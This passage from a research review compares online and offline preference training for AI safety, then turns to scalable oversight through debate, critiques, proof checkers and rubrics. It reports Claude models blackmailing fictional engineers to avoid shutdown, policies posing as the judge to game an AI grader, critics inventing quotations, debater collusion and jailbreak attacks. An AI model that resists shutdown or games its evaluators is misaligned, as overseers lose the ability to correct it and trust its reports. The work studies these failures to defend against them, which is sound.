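| Online DPO, one round | 86.7 | −3.22 |
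| Online DPO, four rounds | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5 | 1.69 |

Plain DPO did badly, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the dataset's responses and the model's own. Fine-tuning on safe responses from the dataset before DPO added 16 points, which fits the coverage condition because it moved the reference policy toward the data. But this result doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, since imitating safe responses also teaches safety directly.

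Filtering the pairs so that each one set a safe response against an unsafe one added another 24 points. When both responses are unsafe, the label trains the model to make one unsafe response more likely than another, and when both are safe, the label contains no information about safety. So a good part of DPO's deficit came from the content of the labels, which none of the three explanations addresses.

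Even the best offline run left 4.2% of responses unsafe, compared with 0.5% for PPO. Four rounds of online DPO closed that gap with the same loss function, which suggests that the offline runs lacked fresh responses and a reward model to label them. But online DPO remained much less helpful than PPO. The test prompts also came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so even a 99.9% safety rate isn't evidence that a model would be safe against determined attackers.

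Xu and colleagues also ran the comparison on CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, with the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. Test cases determined which programs were correct, so the labels were nearly perfect. The starting model solved 15.2% of the test problems when it could submit 10 of its 1,000 attempts at each one. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while online DPO lowered it to 3.2%. Offline DPO lowered it to zero, and the model often wrote meaningless fragments of code.

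The simpler-reward explanation predicts this difference between the two tasks. Online DPO kept up with PPO when the model mainly had to decide whether to comply, but collapsed when it had to write long programs whose parts depend on one another. The result could also reflect a problem specific to DPO's loss, since inefficient learning alone wouldn't leave a model far worse than it started. Either way, reliable labels didn't make offline training adequate for writing long programs.

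### Whose responses the pairs contain

The coverage condition predicts that a model should learn safety best from its own responses. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More is Less* with six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built preference pairs for 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts in seven ways and trained each model with DPO. They then gave each model 100 prompts from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o rated the response at the most harmful of five levels. The results are averages over the six models.

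| Winning response | Losing response | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, highest scored | The model's own, lowest scored | 14 |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the pool | 22 |
| Human-preferred, from the dataset | Human-rejected, from the dataset | 26 |
| Best from a pool of 6 models | Worst from the pool | 28 |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54 |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 55 |
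| Human-preferred, from the dataset | The model's own | 57 |

A reward model picked the winners and losers in the first, second and fourth rows, so comparing the model's own responses with the two pools changes only where the responses came from. Training on the model's own responses led to half to two thirds as many successful attacks as training on the pools, which supports the coverage condition fairly directly. By the standard of earlier sections, however, that recipe is close to one round of online DPO.

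The winning responses in the last row come from the same human-labeled dataset as in the third row. Changing only the losing responses more than doubled the rate of successful attacks. Wang and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on those pairs dropped to near zero within a few training steps. They conclude that the model learned the stylistic difference between the two sources and very little about safety. Matching the pairs for length, formatting or relevance to the prompt didn't help.

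The labels may also be part of the problem. In the last three rows, the model's own response is always labeled as the rejected one, whether or not it is harmful. The models had already had some safety fine-tuning, so some of the rejected responses were probably sensible refusals, and DPO would have made them less likely. This would be the same fault that Xu and colleagues removed by filtering.

On general benchmarks such as MMLU, the seven recipes gave almost the same results, and Wang and colleagues conclude that safety is especially sensitive to the source of the data. That may be right, but these benchmarks mostly use multiple-choice questions to test knowledge, which preference training barely changes.

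Their results also make some comparisons between online and offline safety training hard to interpret. For example, *QA-LIGN* (2025) compares GRPO with DPO on the same harmful prompts, but the responses in the DPO pairs come from two other models. The preferred response is always from a safety-tuned Llama model, and the rejected one is from an uncensored version of it. If DPO does poorly in this setup, the cause could be the pairs as much as the lack of online sampling.

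### Unfamiliar prompts and new attacks

Good offline data can produce a model that does as well as PPO on harmful prompts from new sources. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on general instructions and about 10,800 safety comparisons. They tested the resulting models on held-out prompts from the safety dataset and on two other sets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model answered when it should have refused.

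| Training | Familiar source | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, no safety data | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| ORPO (offline) | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| KTO (offline) | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| DPO (offline) | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| PPO (online) | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |

ORPO combines a preference loss with imitation of the winning response, and KTO learns from labels on single responses instead of pairs. On both unfamiliar sets, the three offline methods differed from one another far more than DPO differed from PPO, so the quality of offline training depends heavily on the method. The supervised row shows only the starting point for training, because that model never saw the safety data.

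DPO may have tied with PPO because Janiak and colleagues kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Xu and colleagues' plain DPO model gave safe responses only 55% of the time, but the same filtering raised that to 95.8%. Janiak and colleagues may also have held PPO back by limiting how far it could move from the reference policy, which they did because it began refusing harmless requests when it moved further.

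DPO still answered 11% of the BeaverTails prompts, which is far from acceptable. None of these prompts was an optimized attack. Janiak and colleagues also acknowledge that safety datasets overlap so much that it is hard to tell which prompts are unfamiliar.

Two newer studies give mixed evidence on attacks. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) examines an attack that gets models to answer a harmful question by batching it with harmless ones. DPO training on batches of five questions cut the attack's success rate to zero on batches of twelve, even when the harmless questions were of kinds not in the training data. So offline refusal training can carry over to longer prompts and new subjects, at least when developers have trained against the attack.

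Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, build on the finding that DPO safety training tends to be brittle on unfamiliar prompts. They kept the DPO loss but put the training data in a planned order. Across three model families, this reduced the rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of five kinds of jailbreak by 16.5 points. Tang and colleagues also found that the order of the pairs matters, although in their experiment the best order came from an online run. Some of the apparent weakness of offline training may therefore come from shuffling the data.

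### Training that carried over to unlike situations

All of this concerns refusing requests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied behavior in agentic tasks, where earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They conclude that Anthropic's safety training at the time, which was mostly chat, didn't carry over to these tasks, so the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how AIs behave in stories.

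They measured how often a model misbehaved in tests that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Their best-known results come from supervised fine-tuning of Claude Sonnet 4, which had a misalignment rate of 22% before this training.

| Supervised training data | Misalignment rate (%) |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 transcripts in which the model resists a similar temptation | 15 |
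| Similar transcripts that also give ethical reasons for resisting | about 3 |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1 |
| A much smaller set of chats advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1 |

The advice chats contained 3 million tokens, against 85 million in the largest set of temptations. They were also very different from the test, because in the chats the model only advises a person facing a dilemma, while in the test it faces the dilemma itself and can act. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why), and without that step the misalignment rate was 19%.

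Another experiment trained a base model to predict the text of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then fine-tuned it on chats in the ordinary way. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The experiment also used a fixed dataset and no reward.

Reinforcement learning played a smaller role. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the chat environments where they rewarded harmless behavior. Although the tools were useless for the tasks, the model improved somewhat faster on the misalignment tests. They also ran reinforcement learning on models with and without the document training, and the benefits of the documents persisted.

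So training on fixed data can change behavior in situations very unlike the data. This doesn't show that offline *preference* training is enough, because these experiments used imitation and document prediction, and none compared an online learner with an offline one. Claude Sonnet 4 had also been through reinforcement learning before the supervised experiments began. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, which suggests that the content of the data mattered more than the training method. They regard their methods as an addition to good reinforcement learning, not a replacement.

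When they selected transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, the results were worse than when they used a language model told to look for the specific misbehavior. They suggest that the preference model was poorly calibrated about appropriate behavior in agentic settings. A person can easily recognize blackmail, but a preference model trained on chat apparently didn't score it reliably in those settings.

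Results like these are unusual. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. In the May results, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero after Anthropic trained it on the artificial temptations, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

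Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten failures have public benchmarks, so the agents could measure whether a fix worked. Anthropic also cautions that nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

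That caution matters because models are usually trained further after safety training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught the open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution that included avoiding harm, using documents, supervised examples and reinforcement learning. They then used more reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems. After 60 steps, the models with constitution training gave harmful answers to 60% of new disguised requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. After 120 steps there was almost no difference. Offline safety training could meet every condition above and still fail if a later stage of training rewards the wrong behavior.

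### Does weaker optimization make offline training safer?

Even if offline training doesn't match online training, it may be safer when raters make systematic mistakes, because it is a weaker optimizer and doesn't search for new responses that exploit those mistakes.

The experiment by Khursheed and colleagues shows how quickly an online learner can pick up behavior that a faulty reward favors. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with constitution training reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade is "just a small weapon". The original model did so before only 34% of its harmful answers. But the researchers made the reward wrong on purpose, and they didn't train a model offline for comparison. The closest measured comparison is the experiment with randomly flipped labels, in which online DPO ended up far worse than offline DPO once 45% of the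 labels were wrong.

The coverage theorem and the experiments on offline overoptimization suggest that offline training has less control than online training over responses outside the data.

In the earlier example with two openings, DPO left the model complying with "Of course" 25% of the time, because no pair included that opening. Online training would sample the opening and score it with the reward model. If it scores like any other harmful reply, compliance falls to 0.4%. But if the reward model has a blind spot and scores it half a point above a refusal, the best policy for that reward complies practically every time. With these invented numbers, online training leads to less compliance on average than DPO as long as the chance of such a blind spot is below about one in four.

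For openly harmful requests, the chance is probably much lower than that, because raters can recognize the harm and reward models can learn to. This fits the results of Xu and colleagues, in which 99.5% of PPO's responses were safe, compared with 55.4% of plain DPO's. For work that raters can't check, the chance could easily be higher, and the argument from weaker optimization has some force there. But the 25% isn't safe either, and it came from the starting model's behavior, which offline training didn't correct.

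Developers who want weaker optimization can also get it while still sampling online, by stopping early or strengthening the KL penalty. HyPO, for example, restrains unseen responses without searching for ones that score well. Weaker optimization is therefore much less of a reason to prefer offline training, although He and colleagues found that DPO had the higher win rate when both policies stayed close to the reference.

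Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under mild assumptions, DPO and similar losses can't improve a policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference policy is already ideal. For example, if the reference policy already splits 73 to 27 between two acceptable answers, exactly as raters do, DPO with β at 0.1 still multiplies the odds of the more popular one by 22,000. In safety training, this could mean spoiling good behavior on harmless requests while fixing behavior on harmful ones. But the usual online objective has the same best policy if the reward model fits the comparisons exactly, so this defect gives no reason to prefer online training and adds no support to the reply.

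## Helping raters check, or replacing them with sound checkers

People who can reliably judge hard tasks are scarce. Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours of expert time to spend on a model that writes safety assessments. Each of the three explanations for the online advantage implies a different way to use those hours. These recommendations are inferences from the explanations, and experiments support only parts of them.

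### Where expert hours should go

If a reward is simpler to learn than a policy, experts should judge answers instead of writing them, and developers should train a reward model on their judgments. The choice of answers to judge matters, because labels can't teach a reward model to tell correctness from appearance when the correct answer also looks better. That was true of 80% of pairs in the earlier example, so only about 200 of 1,000 random pairs would help.

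Developers could find more of the useful pairs by looking for answers on which ordinary raters and an AI judge disagree. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI judgments on 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous. A committee of three people was right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Experts could settle these disagreements. But both were wrong on another 22%, and looking for disagreements misses cases where they give the same wrong answer, so experts should also label some answers picked at random.

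If online training works better because reward models generalize, experts should mostly label easier assessments that they can judge reliably, and use their remaining hours to audit the reward model on hard ones. An audit can be fairly small. If experts check 300 of the reward model's verdicts and agree with 80% of them, the standard error is about 2 points. The audit labels stop being an independent test once developers train on them or use them to decide when to stop training. According to Bowkis and colleagues, an audit has to establish that success on the training task tracks success on the real one, that this still holds in deployment, and that the model's performance carries over.

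If coverage is decisive, experts should label what the current model writes and keep labeling as it changes. In Reddy M and Karmakar's program-writing experiments, labels on the programs that the learned scorer was selecting were about 10 times as efficient as labels on random programs. They also repeated the GRPO run in which the true reward had collapsed, but refitted the reward model during training on a 10% stream of results from running the programs. The final true reward was six times as high. Refitting on the same number of labels from a language model worked less well, so the labels had to be correct as well as recent.

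All three explanations support having experts judge the current model's own answers, training a reward model on most of those judgments, and holding back a random share for audits. They differ on how hard the tasks should be. The coverage explanation favors tasks like those the model will face in deployment, while the generalization explanation favors tasks the experts can judge reliably. Labels from experts who are guessing are useless under all three explanations, so the first priority should be choosing tasks the experts can judge reliably.

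A group of specialists can sometimes judge work that no member could judge alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the checking by field and learns from complementary labels, which only rule an answer out. For example, a statistician might reject a safety assessment because its sampling is flawed, without being able to approve the rest of it.

### How critiques, debate and decomposition are meant to work

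The advice so far treats rater competence as fixed. Research on scalable oversight tries to raise it, usually by having AI systems help the rater.

The simplest way to help raters is to show them a critique. For example, a hurried rater may well like the reply to the professor that invents a family emergency. If a second model points out that the student never mentioned an emergency, the rater only has to check that claim against the student's question, instead of searching the reply for any possible flaw. This assumes that the critic can find the flaw and will report it, and that the rater can confirm it once it's pointed out. If the rater can't judge the critique, another model can critique the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) studies chains of this kind, which help only if each new level is easier to judge than the last.

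Debate gives the critic an incentive to search hard for mistakes. One model proposes an answer, another criticizes it, and the two may exchange rebuttals. Training rewards whichever model the judge sides with. Ideally, the exchange narrows the dispute to something the judge can check. If the critic identifies which half of a 1,000-step argument contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on, the judge has only one step left to check after ten rounds.

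In theory, debate greatly extends what a limited judge can certify. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that the certifiable problems are exactly those in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP. The paper adds that certifying answers isn't enough, because a model also has to learn to produce them, and argues that oversight research should focus on learning.

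Debate also assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, that the debaters are about equally skilled, and that they don't collude. Narrowing the dispute works only if the critic knows where the mistake is, but a long argument can be wrong without either debater being able to say which step failed.

Iterated amplification relies on decomposing the task. A person breaks a question into parts that weak AI systems can answer, then combines the answers. A model learns to imitate this whole process and then helps with harder questions. The method assumes that people can find a safe way to divide the task and that no flaw depends on how the parts fit together. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks and proposes training a stronger AI to do the dividing.

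Someone also has to decide which parts people should check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a system in which an AI answered the subtasks it was confident about and passed the rest to people. The system did better than unaided people or the AI alone on long reading-comprehension questions, but it failed at detecting deception. On two deception datasets, the AI was confident about nearly everything, so it passed only 2.3% and 4.0% of the subtasks to people.

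### Training against an assisted judge

Most experiments on assistance measure whether it helps a judge with a fixed set of answers. That is too easy a test for preference training, where the policy keeps changing in response to the judge's mistakes. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first significant gain in judge accuracy from training the debaters. The strongest evidence on whether debate produces a better policy is from Google DeepMind, where Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI judge in place of human raters.)

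The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward was the share of votes in favor. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against. Neither version used the true answers in training.

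In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. The policy learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the judge largely kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy leveled off instead of falling.

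| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 |
| True answers | 77.3 |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the true answers. The 2-point difference in peak accuracy is small. It matters more that accuracy did not decline under debate, because without the true answers, nobody would know when to stop the baseline run. However, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and spent only half of each batch on solutions. At any given step, the policy had therefore received less training in exploiting the judge, which may explain some of the stability.

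Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster, but a rebuttal from the proposer made up for much of the difference, though it added nothing with the standard judge.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even then, critics used bold type and capital letters, and with the weakened judge they invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training by default leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

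In one side experiment, they used the true answers to train a model to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. In another, they used the same answers to reward a critic for convincing a fixed judge of the correct verdict, and the critic improved slowly. These results support using scarce expert labels to improve the evaluator directly, instead of training a critic to persuade a fixed one.

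They also trained on only a fifth of the problems. With rewards based on true answers, accuracy on new problems fell considerably, but with rewards from the judge, the gains in reward still carried over well to new problems. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalizes more easily than learning to do mathematics, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem. If so, generalizing well can help a policy exploit its evaluator as well as learn the task.

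This judge was a language model, so the result leaves open whether debate helps people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with non-experts. They chose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The study arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When people instead talked to a single adviser who argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

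So debate helped to correct false beliefs. But the percentages suggest a sample of 92 people, and in a sample that small, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing between two statements. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when debate helps. The study tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three pairs, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic classified answers better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized the critique. A single critique provided nearly all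 of the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could easily check both conditions before training.

### Errors that survive assistance

The main objection to assisted oversight is that training will reinforce the errors that assistance doesn't expose. Suppose unaided raters accept half of all wrong answers, and critiques reduce this to a fifth. If the wrong answers they still accept share a feature that the policy can learn to produce, training will make that feature more common. Once every wrong answer has it, raters will accept them all, with or without critiques.

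Assistance can also lead raters to make new errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues had 416 people answer questions with and without help. In one assisted condition, Claude Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into subtasks and filled in the ones it was confident about. The table shows how often the three-person committees were right.

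| | No help → candidate answers from Sonnet | No help → subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. On detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have thought the Gemini assistant was a modest success. (The conditions weren't a randomized comparison, and on two of the eight datasets the assistants couldn't search the web while the models they were compared with could.)

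When raters repeat the mistakes of the model that helps them, their errors are systematic, so collecting more labels doesn't remove them. If that model is related to the policy, raters will tend to approve the errors the policy is likely to make.

One way to help raters check is to show them evidence without a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI system that researched whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The system alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided people. But on the 280 sentences out of 1,918 where the system was least confident, people did better, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to unaided people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing people the search results and quotations the system had found raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the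 system's conclusion and confidence, they relied on the system too much.

That is a real gain on a realistic task, but it may be fragile, because even the evidence stopped helping as the raters gained practice. The method also needs a system that can flag its likely errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues tried 260 ways of deciding between human and AI answers. Even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than using whichever source was better overall.

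Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post for the DeepMind team that shares its paper's title, reply instead that developers discard the critic after training and keep only the policy that writes the first answer. The critic can therefore be allowed to bluff, as a defense attorney might, as long as the pressure improves the first answers. They see people's role as designing the rules of the debate and auditing the results, because nobody can read every transcript when a single attempt at a task may run to millions of tokens.

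The mathematics results fit this, since accuracy held up even though the critics behaved badly. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton needed the true answers to see that it had. On a task that nobody can check, a policy would win its debates whether it had learned to withstand honest criticism or bluffing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also grant that even in theory the method fails if the debaters collude, and they hope to start with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude.

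### Proof checkers

Some tasks allow a check that persuasion cannot affect. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can verify. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, Lean's axioms and earlier results. Users can also export a proof and have an independent program check it, as Lean's creator, de Moura, points out in *Lean* (2026). The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem this solves, which is that no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on.

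A language model that judges answers tends to become less reliable as the policy improves. For example, when the smallest Qwen model filtered the largest one's answers, it made them worse. Lean's kernel is far simpler than any language model, but barring bugs, it checks a proof that no mathematician could have found as reliably as it checks a student's. This makes it the clearest case of a reward that can keep improving a policy beyond human skill.

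The online advantage is also easy to explain with a proof checker, because every attempt gets a new, correct label. Reddy M and Karmakar cite two DeepMind systems trained with sound checkers. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players by playing against itself, with the rules of Go deciding who won. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training on millions of formal problems, with Lean checking its proofs.

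Checkers are just as useful for finished work. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI released ten results, along with Lean versions, on problems whose main question had gone at least a decade without progress. Each result cost less than $2,000, although OpenAI didn't say how many failed attempts it had paid for.

In a larger release, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on unsolved mathematics problems and withdrew three of them a day later (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*).

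Even a proof checker can't catch every kind of mistake. Lean rejects a proof if a wrong sign makes a step invalid, but if the wrong sign is in the statement of the theorem, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People have to check that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, and the differences can be subtle. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula that looks familiar may mean something else. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them and the proof is trivial.

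A mismatch between the formal statement and the intended problem matters more in training than in ordinary mathematics, because a policy that chooses its own formal statements can earn reward by stating something easy that looks like the hard problem. People should therefore fix the statement in advance or check it separately from the proof. Either way they have much less to read, since a theorem that takes a page to state may take hundreds of pages to prove. They must also judge whether the result is new and worth having, and whether the written explanation matches the formal proof.

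Most work that raters can't check has no formal statement to give to a checker. Reddy M and Karmakar give the example of a claim that a drug target is promising, and a claim that an AI system is safe to deploy is similar. They add that insisting on checkable formats may exclude sound reasoning that is hard to formalize. Developers can sometimes separate out a part of the work that has a sound check. For example, rerunning an evaluation can confirm the failure rate that a safety assessment reports, but not that the evaluation measured the right thing.

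### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, which a language model applies to each response. Rubrics are less sound than proof checkers but cover many more tasks. They also save expert time, because an expert can write the criteria once and the model can use them to grade thousands of answers. But because a model still judges whether an answer meets the criteria, a policy can learn to exploit that model.

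Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, show this in creative writing. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed rubric, its reward rose steadily, but its win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve. They attribute this partly to the single overall score, which doesn't show which criterion the policy failed, and partly to the target never changing.

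Their method begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 training steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria, each of the first four gets one eighth. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the policy's stories two at a time on each criterion, and a story's reward is its weighted share of wins. Training this way continued to help beyond 1,000 steps, whereas training with the fixed rubric stopped helping after a few hundred.

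Human readers preferred the new model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. On one writing benchmark, its win rate against the starting model was 73.9%, compared with 57.5% for training with a fixed rubric. On another, the two methods were nearly equal, at 80.9 and 80.3. The method also raised scores on the health conversation benchmark HealthBench by 14.6% over the starting model.

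Comparing answers in pairs may not explain the difference. Motwani and colleagues argue that relative judgments are harder to exploit than absolute scores. But in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy exploited the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions at once than when it saw one. The tasks and judges differed, so both could be right.

People can tell whether they enjoy a story, so the 70.5% is good evidence of improvement in writing. It is much weaker evidence for tasks where readers can't recognize a good answer. For a safety assessment, a rubric could include "reports how many tests the system failed", which a program can check against the test logs. It could also include "the tests would have revealed a dangerous system", which a policy may learn to appear to satisfy without doing so. The rubric's author can also leave out a criterion. Reviewers are less likely to notice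 a missing criterion than a wrong one if they resemble the models that Chen and colleagues asked to review answer keys. Experts' time is probably best used to find missing criteria and audit the ones that only an expert can judge.
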